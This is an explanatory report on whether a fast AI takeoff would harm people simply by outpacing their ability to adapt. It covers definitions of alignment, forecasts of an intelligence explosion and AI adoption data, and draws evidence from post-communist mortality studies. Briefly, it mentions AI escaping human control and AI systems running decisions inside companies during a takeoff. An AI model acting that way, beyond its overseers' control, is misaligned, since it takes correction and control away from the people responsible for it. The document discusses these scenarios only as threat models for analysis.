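# Would a fast AI takeoff be misaligned with human interests because people could not adapt to it?

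## The argument and its terms

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that an AI-driven transformation of society could be bad for people just because it happened too fast. On this view, most people want large changes spread over a long time, and they need that time to find new work, rebuild institutions and settle into new customs. If AI remade the world within a few years, the result would go against what people want and need, even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked. The larger debate about AI risk has mostly concerned machines that escape human control.

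### Takeoff, intelligence explosion and explosive growth

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a short paper for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count a takeoff as fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and as slow if it lasts years or decades. That threshold is too strict for a question about human adaptation, because even three years is a very short time for a town that has lost its main trade. In this report, a fast takeoff means one that takes a few years or less. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also offer two possible end points: when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas, and when AI does almost all economically productive work. These may not happen at the same time. AI could surpass every human scientist years before it changed how children go to school, so anyone discussing a fast takeoff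 has to specify whether AI ability or daily life is changing fast.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress accelerates. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually cited as 1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good added that this machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

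Good's reasoning is about machine ability, whereas explosive growth means that world output doubles every year or faster. An economy that doubles every T years grows at a yearly rate of 2^(1/T) − 1. World output now doubles about every 15 years, so it grows by just under 5 percent a year and multiplies by about 1.6 in a decade. If it doubled every year, it would grow by 100 percent a year and multiply about a thousandfold in a decade. Some people set a much lower threshold. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, the host has in mind a world economy that doubles every five years or less, which means growth of at least about 15 percent a year and at least a fourfold rise in a decade. People who could live with a fourfold rise might not cope with a thousandfold one, so it matters which threshold a writer is using.

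### Aligned with whom?

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a deliberately narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers motives but not knowledge or skill. An assistant who mistakenly buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to get what the employer wanted. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property intent alignment.

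Intent alignment does not cover a system's effects on people other than its operator. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) therefore distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues its operator's goals regardless of harm to third parties, while a socially aligned system pursues society's goals and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one example, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation model to keep users engaged on a social network. The model succeeds but harms society by sharply increasing political polarization, and Mark leaves it running.

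The most important term for the question of pace is alignment with human interests, which means that the outcome serves people in general and not only those who direct the AI. It is close to social alignment but describes the overall outcome rather than the goals of any single system. The difference matters when many systems act at once. If a thousand firms each direct an AI to cut costs, and each AI does so competently and honestly, together they might eliminate an occupation in eighteen months, even though every AI followed its instructions and no operator asked for that result.

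Taking "people in general" as the beneficiary still leaves open what it means to serve them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that follows people's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values, and he warns that AI could be safe and reliable yet far from what is best or what people truly desire. The argument about pace draws on several of these targets at once: what people want now, what they would want after more thought, and what is good for them whether they want it or not.

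### The post "Against Explosive Growth"

*Against Explosive Growth*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites that host much of the discussion of AI risk, states the argument compactly. It replies to a forecast by Carl Shulman, an independent researcher. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a podcast interview of June 2024, Shulman described a world economy that doubles in well under a year once AI and robots can do nearly all human work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks.) He thought it more likely than not that this transition would clearly begin within twenty years, and he expected that ordinary redistribution could eventually let people consume as much as a billionaire does now. He allowed that even someone strongly in favour of growth might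 prefer doubling every year, which would still be explosive growth, to doubling every month.

The post's author took one of Shulman's premises to be that people will simply want all this. Shulman also considered other drivers, and gave most weight to military rivalry between states. The author agrees that explosive growth is fairly likely if business continues as usual, but disagrees with Shulman about whether it would be good.

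The case rests on a thought experiment with two versions. In the first, AGI arrives within the next three to forty years and its makers align it with humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer and more clearly. In the second, humanity first pauses for a "long reflection" to deliberate about its values, then builds AI to serve the conclusions. The author expects no explosive growth this century in either case.

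Five reasons follow. First, people dislike shocks. They like very gradual change or brief experiments with big change, and the variety they enjoy comes at roughly the pace of the seasons. Second, they value trust built on reciprocity, dignity, recognition from a community and feeling useful, and they would accept some friction and continue to need one another to keep these. Third, they prefer the authentic to the simulated, so few would choose to live full-time in virtual reality. Fourth, they value wilderness and, more generally, otherness. Fifth, a large enough majority think of themselves as *Homo sapiens* and see their flourishing as tied to that, so they would not remake human nature any time soon, though they might leave the option open for later generations.

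Of the five reasons, only the dislike of shocks is directly about speed. The other four are objections to the future Shulman describes, and they would apply equally if its robot companions and loss of wilderness took three centuries to arrive. A reader who accepts all five has good grounds to dislike that future but, so far, only one reason to think it would be better if it came slowly.

The author infers from the thought experiment that if AI serving humanity's considered wishes would not bring explosive growth, then a world with explosive growth is probably one in which AI serves something else. The author suspects this would be profit, power, consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay), instant gratification, short-term individual comfort, or national security as understood in present geopolitics. Such a world would lose, among other things,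 goods that people can secure only by deliberating and coordinating in ways that markets fail to allow or actively suppress. The author calls this outcome a calamity, less bad than extinction but arguably the most likely default, and especially bad if it makes poor values permanent.

The author calls the post a "hot take" whose core took about ten minutes to write, and has only low to medium confidence about what humanity's idealized wishes would contain. The author is surer that those wishes would not place a high intrinsic value on profit, power and the rest. That does not rule out a wish for very rapid growth, because people who cared nothing for profit in itself could still, after long reflection, want such growth as a means, for instance to end a disease sooner. Readers who replied to the post raised other doubts, suggesting that most people would happily see their own income soar and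 that growth could in principle leave those who prefer a slow life undisturbed.

### The four premises

The argument can stand without the post's views on wilderness and virtual reality, and it gains from an explicit claim about human limits, which the post lacks. It then has four premises:

1. Speed: an intelligence explosion would transform daily life within years.
2. Adaptation: people cannot adjust at that rate without serious loss.
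3. Preference: people want gradual change, and would still want it on reflection.
4. Alignment: an AI aligned with human interests would respect that limit and that wish.

If all four hold, an intelligence explosion that transformed daily life at that rate would not be aligned with human interests.

Even if Good was right that machines could design better machines, the forecast that daily life will change quickly could be wrong. If AI designed a thousand new drugs in a year but clinical trials, building factories and training doctors took as long as ever, AI ability would have taken off without an equally fast change in daily life.

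Adaptation is the adjustment of people, occupations, institutions and customs to new conditions without serious lasting loss. Suppose an occupation with a million members is going to disappear. If this takes forty years, it can happen mostly through retirement, as fewer young people enter the trade, but if it takes two years, most of the million lose their living in mid-career. The end state is the same, but the adjustment cost differs. This is the loss caused by making a change at a given speed, regardless of whether the end state is better. The Adaptation premise is that the adjustment cost of a fast AI takeoff would be severe, and someone can accept it while believing that the world after the change would be a great improvement.

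People may also welcome the outcome of a change and still prefer to reach it slowly. The premise covers both what people want now and what they would want under ideal conditions, because present wishes can rest on ignorance or habit. *Against Explosive Growth* moves rather quickly from the first to the second, taking people's tendency to like gradual change as a guide to what they would ideally want. That preference might not survive ideal conditions.

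Adaptation and Preference are also independent, so either can be true without the other. A person may be unable to keep up with a change she wants, or may cope well with one she never wanted. A narrower argument could therefore remain if one premise were dropped. Without Preference, it would be a complaint about harm, and without Adaptation, a complaint about disregarded wishes.

The argument then depends largely on what "respect" means in the Alignment premise. It could mean that people's wish for gradual change takes priority over all their other wishes. Anything faster would then be misaligned by definition, but it is hard to see why this wish should have such priority. "Respect" could also mean that an aligned AI would weigh the wish for gradual change alongside the others, including the wish not to die of a curable illness. This reading is easier to believe, but under it the four premises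 no longer guarantee the conclusion, because fast change might serve people best on balance.

### Evidence of failure, or the failure itself

One might draw two different conclusions about a world in which AI has brought explosive growth. One is that the growth is evidence that AI is serving some goal other than human interests. The other is that the fast change is itself the failure, whatever goals lie behind it. *Against Explosive Growth* includes both ideas without separating them. It infers from the growth that AI is misdirected, and it also regards the shock as unwelcome in itself.

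Explosive growth is stronger evidence of misalignment the less likely it would be under well-aligned AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 50 percent chance of serving humanity's considered wishes, and that explosive growth has a 70 percent chance if it does not. If explosive growth has only a 10 percent chance under AI that does serve those wishes, then by Bayes' rule observing it lowers the probability of good alignment from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. If that chance is 40 percent instead, the probability falls only to about 36 percent. The inference is therefore only as reliable as our knowledge of what humanity would want on reflection, which is the part of the case the post's author is least confident about.

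The claim that fast change is itself the failure does not depend on inferring an AI's hidden goals. If auditors could read those goals directly and found nothing wrong with them, explosive growth would give them no further evidence about the goals, but people would still lose their occupations and customs too quickly to replace them. A cap on growth would directly address harm caused by the pace of change, but it would only slow an AI that serves profit or power, without changing its goals.

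### The separate argument from safety

A better-known argument against a fast takeoff is that it leaves less time to make AI safe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that safety researchers today do not know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work may turn out to be useless. A slow takeoff would give researchers a period when they could see the problem much more clearly, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, and the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people should generally push for a slow takeoff but aim present safety research at fast ones, where extra work would make the most difference. Shulman likewise said in the 80,000 Hours interview that people would be far better able to respond if the transition took twenty years instead of two.

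This safety argument and the argument from adaptation both favour going slowly, but for different reasons. The safety argument depends on how fast AI ability grows relative to research on controlling it, while the adaptation argument depends on how fast daily life changes relative to people's capacity and willingness to change with it. If someone proved that advanced AI would never act against its operators, the worry about time for testing and correction would largely disappear, but the worry that people cannot absorb the change would not. If instead an AI shot past human ability inside a sealed laboratory, with no effect on anyone's work or home, nobody outside would have anything to adapt to, yet the safety concern would be at its most acute. Good's proviso about a docile machine belongs to the safety argument, since the adaptation argument applies even when the machine is docile.

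## How fast a takeoff would change daily life

The Speed premise holds that an intelligence explosion would transform daily life within years. AI ability, technology and industry, and daily life can change at different speeds. AI ability is what the best systems can do. Technology and industry are what the world knows how to make and how much of it factories, farms and power stations produce. Daily life is what ordinary people do and encounter, including their work, their purchases, and how a school or clinic treats them. The premise is true only if a rapid rise in AI ability leads to rapid change in the other two.

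### What a decade of fast growth amounts to

At 3 percent a year, an ordinary rate for a healthy economy, output multiplies by 1.03^10, or 1.34, in a decade. The table compares this with faster rates, and its last column gives how many years of 3 percent growth would produce the same multiple.

| Growth rate | Output after ten years | Years needed at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 1.34 times | 10 |
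| Doubling every five years | 4 times | 47 |
| Doubling every year | 1,024 times | 234 |
| Doubling every six months | 1,048,576 times | 469 |

A decade of yearly doubling would multiply output about a thousandfold, as much as growth of 3 percent a year would have done from the 1790s to today. But such multiples are a poor guide to daily life. No household can eat a thousand times as much food, so most of the extra output would have to be something else, perhaps robots, power plants and computer chips that few people ever see. Daily life can also change sharply with hardly any growth. If an insurer replaces ten thousand clerks with software, the clerks lose their jobs at once, even though national output barely changes at first.

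### From research effort to a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They start from human research effort, which depends on the number of researchers and their productivity and grows by about 4 percent a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to match it, and estimate that this number grows about 25-fold a year.

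That figure is the product of two trends. The cost of running a model of a given quality falls about tenfold a year. For example, one level of performance cost $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in late 2022, and within three years its cost had fallen to about $0.04. The stock of hardware for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400 percent, which is 600 times the human rate.

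Such growth makes little difference while AI contributes almost nothing. If AI effort now equaled a thousandth of human effort, at this rate it would reach 2.5 percent of the human total after one year, about 60 percent after two, and more than fifteen times the total after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match human research effort within two decades, and possibly well within one.

They then estimate how much AI effort would grow in the decade after it reached parity. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer increase the computation used to train new models, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Each year, algorithms still become about 2.5 times as efficient and the hardware for running models doubles, so AI effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, it keeps growing 25-fold a year, or about a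 hundred trillion-fold over the decade.

More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress, because discoveries become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and because many researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year.

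The requirement is so large because, if we ignore duplication and assume that progress depends on total effort, a decade's effort must add up to about as much as a century's. A century in which effort grows by 4 percent a year adds up to about 1,240 times the first year's effort. A decade in which effort doubles every year adds up to 1,023 times, and by the tenth year effort is 512 times its starting level. The conservative scenario involves some 17,000 times the necessary effort but yields only a little over three centuries of progress instead of one, so the model already includes steeply diminishing returns.

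The calculation so far assumes that research consists only of thinking. To allow for laboratories, equipment and slow experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which even their conservative scenario exceeds a thousand times over. They add that AI could design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless the world agrees to slow AI down.

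The allowance for physical limits is the weakest part of this estimate. It is a judgement, and it may be wrong to express it as a multiple of effort, because a million more AI statisticians would not shorten a two-year clinical trial.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration to be uneven, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology advancing much faster than particle physics and drug development. Human thought, learning and conversation would hardly speed up, and institutions with fixed timetables might not either. Their example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. To convey the mismatch, they imagine the last century with the same technological change but with people awake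 for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could arrive in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This is a fair answer to doubts about technology as a whole, but it gives little support to the Speed premise, because a decade that brought a hundred years of mathematics and theoretical economics but no new medicines might leave most people living much as before.

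MacAskill and Moorhouse think new technology would transform the physical world through a further step, which they call an industrial explosion. At present, a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If robots could do almost all skilled manual work, they could build factories that made more robots, and industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that today's general-purpose robots are about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. They expect a relatively gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

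### Adoption at the speed of people

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades. They distinguish invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods) and diffusion (the spread of those products through society). Each has its own speed limit. Their argument relies on the limits to innovation and diffusion, so they think it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

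Some of their evidence comes from settings where mistakes can do serious harm. They collected about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection, and found that most relied on techniques that were decades old. One reason for being slow to adopt newer techniques is that complex systems can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which a doctor would do only after suspecting the infection.

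Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers, which took much trial and error.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a product can become available to everyone overnight and still take years to change how people work, even if software spreads much faster than factory equipment. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Much of the knowledge in an organization is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each one.

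If they are right, the Speed and Adaptation premises are in tension, because change that spreads only as fast as people adapt cannot easily outpace them. But the people who set the pace may not bear the consequences. A bank could take five years to prepare its managers for a system that then puts thousands of clerks out of work. Slow diffusion protects those who decide when to adopt, but it protects everyone else only to the extent that it gives them warning and time to prepare.

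### If AI did the adopting

People had to install electric motors, learn to use them and redesign factories around them, which took decades. An AI system that could study a firm, reorganize its work and then do that work would take over part of that adjustment.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organizations, and that this limits how fast it advances. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, asks what would happen if skills learned from games, code and simulations carried over to messier work. Narayanan agrees that this would count against his view, and says he would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably plan a wedding, even if the agent was too slow and expensive to sell.

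Narayanan and Cotra both expect a world in which no company can compete without AI and human chief executives might leave most decisions to it. Narayanan thinks this will come gradually, over decades, while Cotra thinks there is a good chance it will come within a few years. She worries that AI companies will use their systems almost entirely for their own research until those systems are very capable, so that the outside world feels little change for a while and then a great deal at once. She adds that the most cautious adopters determine when AI takes over the last job, but not when its first explosive effects arrive. Narayanan says it would substantially change his mind to see AI systems inside these companies acting as team leaders and moving significant sums of money, as Cotra describes.

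How far such AI would escape the speed limit depends on why adoption is slow in a given area. *Lizka's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, lists five reasons: AI cannot yet do the task well, people cannot tell whether to trust it, customers value having a human do it, adoption simply lags, and people deliberately protect human jobs. The first reason does not apply to AI that handles its own adoption, because such AI is assumed to be capable of the task. The fourth is weaker, because a new firm staffed by AI has no old habits to unlearn and can win customers from an established firm without persuading that firm's managers to change.

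The other three reasons are harder to overcome. People may not trust AI until it has a record of results. A parent who wants a human teacher may still want one however good the alternative becomes. Laws can also require human labour, and Lizka observes that this is sometimes because a group has lobbied for the rule, even though the work plainly does not need a person. Bookkeeping, programming and customer service could therefore change within a few years while schools, courts and clinics changed much more slowly. Competition between firms would widen that gap, since it puts slow adopters at a disadvantage in open markets but has much less effect on courts.

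### Where things stood in late 2026

AI ability has been rising fast. The research organization METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in March 2025 that this length was doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a correction in March lowered some recent scores by up to a fifth. By May, the best models had reached 16 hours, and METR considered measurements above that unreliable with its existing tasks.

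Much of the rapid progress in AI comes from spending more on computing and researchers, so it is not yet an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI's contribution to its own development could keep progress accelerating if those outside inputs stopped growing. Better AI makes research more productive, which leads to better algorithms and then to still better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if the combined strength of these links is greater than one.

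They estimate the return on research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of better algorithms on AI ability at about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of what AI systems can do. For the loop to be strong enough, each one-point rise in the index would then have to make AI research at least 15 percent (1/6.5) more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent, which puts the loop at about 0.6 of the strength it needs.

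Cunningham and colleagues stress that this result is uncertain, and changing one estimate could reverse it. They cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that change alone, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. Mixing estimates from different periods is risky, but it shows that the gap between 9 and 15 percent is too small to support a firm conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also see evidence that the loop is getting stronger. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave roughly even odds that AI-driven software research would produce accelerating progress, and their conservative scenario does not depend on such acceleration.

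Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. This distinction may matter more for daily life. AI could improve explosively at coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while its usefulness elsewhere grew at an ordinary pace. Most people might hardly notice an intelligence explosion of this sort.

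Firms are adopting AI much more slowly than its abilities are improving on tests. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted news report on a Census Bureau study, 18 percent of US firms used AI in some business function in late 2025 and early 2026, and only 2 percent reported job cuts because of it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) described a rise in use from about 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, half a percentage point a month, it would take about 13 more years for every firm to use AI, although new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate.

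Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted Census Bureau survey results released on October 22. Of firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7 percent had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49 employees. Use had risen steadily in every size group since February. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so the large jump from earlier figures does not measure growth in adoption.

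Other surveys find more AI users but limited use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's own small-business programme, in which 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully built it into their core operations.

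These numbers fit what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but they are weak evidence about a takeoff because they measure how quickly people adopt tools that people still have to operate. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is about the years after AI matches human researchers, and Cotra fears that the effects would look small until late in the process.

### What the premise needs

For daily life to change within years, AI would have to become good at ordinary, messy work as well as at improving algorithms. It would also have to come into use without most people and organizations first having to reorganize around it. Changing homes, transport and physical jobs would also require capable robots and the factories to build them. An intelligence explosion might bring all this about, but a rapid rise in AI ability does not guarantee any of it.

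However, the premise does not require every part of life to change at once. A translator whose occupation disappears in two years has lived through a fast transformation, even if her children's school and her doctor's surgery are unchanged. This could happen soonest in office work, because software can be deployed there without new factories and few laws reserve the work for humans. A version of the premise limited to office work is much easier to defend than one about daily life as a whole, and the change it describes would still affect a very large number of people.

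## How well people and institutions adapt to rapid change

The Adaptation premise is that people cannot adjust at the speed of a fast takeoff without serious loss. It covers occupational, psychological, institutional and cultural adaptation. For example, someone whose occupation disappears in two years has to find other work, cope with the loss, deal with public offices that may never have handled so many cases like hers, and work out what a respectable life looks like without the job.

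All four kinds of adaptation failed in parts of Europe after communism fell in 1989. Psychological adaptation means staying emotionally stable under new conditions. Many Russian men who lost their jobs turned to cheap alcohol, possibly to make up for no longer being providers, according to research discussed in *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017). Occupational adaptation means moving into other work at a tolerable wage, which middle-aged, semi-skilled workers from factories and collective farms often could not do. Institutional adaptation means that laws, services and organizations change to fit the new conditions. Soviet enterprises had provided housing, health care and day care. When their new owners stopped, town governments became responsible for these services but lacked the money to provide them. Cultural adaptation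 means acquiring shared norms that make sense of the new life. IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies*, a review of research on the period, describes older people who saw the values they had grown up with vanish overnight.

### Cultural lag and future shock

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn divided culture into a material part, such as tools and factories, and an adaptive part, the laws, customs and beliefs by which people manage the material part. The material part usually changes first, and Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay before the adaptive part catches up. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Dangerous machinery spread through American factories from about 1870, but an injured worker still had to prove that the employer was at fault, a rule that dated from an age of small workshops. Most states did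 not begin to compensate workers regardless of fault until the 1910s, so injured workers and their families suffered from the delay for some forty years.

But Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, so the American delay was probably due more to politics and the courts than to any limit on how fast a society can adapt. Cultural lag is real, but its length depends partly on the choices a society makes.

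The writer Alvin Toffler applied a similar idea to individuals in *Future Shock* (1970). He used the term for the stress and disorientation caused by "too much change in too short a time", which he regarded as a real illness. Much of his evidence was anecdotal or came from extreme situations such as combat and natural disasters. His best numbers came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who published a scale of 43 stressful life events in 1967. They had asked about 400 people to rate how much readjustment each event required. The death of a spouse scored 100, divorce 73, marriage 50, dismissal from work 47 and changing to a different line of work 36. Adding up the scores for a person's recent events gives a rough measure of how fast their life has been changing. Welcome events count as well as unwelcome ones, so the scale suited Toffler's claim that change itself makes people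 ill.

The evidence for that claim was weak. Rahe and his colleagues scored more than 2,500 sailors before a voyage and then recorded who fell ill at sea. Sailors with higher scores were ill more often, but the correlation was only about 0.12, so the scores accounted for little more than 1 percent of the variation in illness. Later researchers separated welcome events from unwelcome ones and found that the unwelcome ones accounted for most of the link with distress. A widow, for example, suffers mainly because her husband has died, and less because her routines have changed.

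The Canadian psychologist Roxane de la Sablonnière has tried to define more exactly when social change becomes harmful. In *Toward a Psychology of Social Change* (2017), she separates incremental change, to which people and institutions can gradually adjust, from dramatic change, which is rapid, breaks up both the social structure and its norms, and threatens people's cultural identity. The fall of the Soviet Union meets her definition of dramatic change, but a new technology that spread in a few years and left families, jobs and institutions recognizable would not. Her definition helps describe what a bad takeoff might be like, but because it combines speed with the other conditions, studies of dramatic change cannot show how much of the harm speed caused.

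### Deaths after communism

The most serious evidence comes from death rates in the former communist countries. *The end of the Soviet Union's anti-alcohol campaign* (Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, 2013) reports that between 1990 and 1994, deaths in Russia rose by 40 percent and male life expectancy fell from 64.2 years to 57.6. IZA World of Labor puts excess deaths across the region at ten million by 2000, although *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?* (Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues, 2021) cites a UNICEF figure of 3.26 million for Eastern Europe in the 1990s. Working-age men suffered most, while death rates among people over 60 did not rise.

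Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, blamed rapid privatization for higher death rates among working-age men. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. A country counted as having mass privatization if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state-owned enterprises to private owners within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. After controlling for changes in income, price and trade reforms and other differences between countries, mass privatization was associated with a 12.8 percent rise in male death rates (95 percent confidence interval 7.9 to 17.7). It was also associated with a 56 percent rise in male unemployment, which they suggested as the link between privatization and the deaths. Where more than 45 percent of people belonged to a social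 organization, the rise in death rates was only 3.4 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Economists soon challenged this result. Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, found that the correlation did not hold up when they recalculated the measure of mass privatization, allowed a short delay before policy affected deaths, or accounted for each country's existing mortality trend. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist male mortality?*, reanalyzed the same data and also rejected the claim.

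Earle disputed the unemployment link too, in a column for CEPR, a network of economists. He and two colleagues had data on nearly every manufacturing firm that Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine inherited from socialism. Domestic owners did not systematically cut jobs after privatization, and foreign owners generally expanded their workforces by 10 to 30 percent. Earle acknowledged that privatization might still have harmed health in some other way, but mass layoffs by new owners no longer looked like a good explanation.

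Bhattacharya and colleagues proposed a different cause, the end of Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol. The campaign ran officially from 1985 to 1988 and cut legal sales by as much as two thirds. They estimate that it prevented about 400,000 deaths a year. After it ended, many of the drinkers it had saved died, and death rates returned to their long-run trend. The regions that had drunk most before the campaign had the largest falls in deaths during it and the largest rises afterwards, even after allowing for local economic conditions.

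This explanation also has problems. According to IZA World of Labor, male life expectancy in Russia fell by another 2.6 years between 1998 and 2002, after a financial crisis. An anti-alcohol campaign that had ended a decade earlier can hardly explain that fall. Azarova and colleagues (2021) found no evidence for the alcohol explanation outside the Russian Far East, in regions that held about 80 percent of the population. Hungary had no such campaign, yet the death rate among Hungarians in their late thirties was 45 percent higher in 1994 than in 1988.

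The 2017 study of Russian towns comes closest to testing speed directly. Azarova and colleagues chose towns that depended on a single large enterprise. In ten "fast" towns, the enterprise had passed at least 90 percent of its shares to private owners within two years, and in ten "slow" towns it had passed less than half. They matched the two groups on eight characteristics, including earlier death rates, health care and income. Interviewers asked residents about the lives and deaths of their parents, siblings and partners, which produced usable records for 12,086 men. Between 1992 and 1998, 10.6 percent of these men died in the fast towns and 9.3 percent in the slow ones. After adjustment for age, education, drinking and other factors, mortality was 13 percent higher in the fast towns, with a confidence interval of 1 to 26 percent.

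Two checks make this result more convincing. Death rates in the fast and slow towns had not differed from 1985 to 1991, before privatization, and there was also no difference between the two groups among relatives who had spent much of the 1990s living elsewhere. All twenty towns were also in the same country, with the same inflation and the same failing central government. But people were recalling events from 20 or more years earlier, and the team included all three researchers who wrote the disputed 2009 study, so an independent replication would be valuable. The comparison also mixes the pace of privatization with the amount of it, because the enterprise in a slow town might still have been largely state-owned in 1998.

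Even if the 13 percent is entirely due to speed, most of the 40 percent rise in Russian deaths needs another explanation. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes how the state gave up control of alcohol almost overnight, just as people were losing their jobs, going without wages and facing hyperinflation and a temporary breakdown of public order. Some of this was rapid change, but much of it was lost income and state collapse, which would have been harmful at any speed.

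Central Europe had a milder crisis. Poland also freed prices and trade quickly, in what people called shock therapy, but it avoided a rise in deaths on Russia's scale, as the World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* notes. Poland did not privatize its large enterprises nearly as fast, though, so its experience is weak evidence for or against the claim of Stuckler and colleagues. The Czech Republic is a better test because it distributed much of its state industry through vouchers in the early 1990s. *Between ‘Pioneers’ of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its ‘Late Followers’* describes a relatively steady decline in Czech mortality over that decade and the next. IZA World of Labor attributes central Europe's recovery to shorter recessions, unemployment benefits, job programmes and smaller rises in inequality. Rapid reform did much less damage where incomes recovered quickly and the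 state could still support people.

### Growth and life satisfaction

Incomes collapsed in the former Soviet Union, but average incomes would presumably rise sharply in a successful AI takeoff. Evidence from growing economies is therefore more relevant, although it covers life satisfaction rather than survival.

The economists Carol Graham and Eduardo Lora described what they called the paradox of unhappy growth in *Paradox and Perception* (2009). In surveys from more than a hundred countries, people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, but among countries with similar incomes, people were less satisfied where the economy had recently grown faster. Growth can bring insecurity and inequality, and raise expectations faster than incomes. But many of the fastest-growing economies in those years were former Soviet republics recovering from collapse, where people had many other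 reasons to be dissatisfied.

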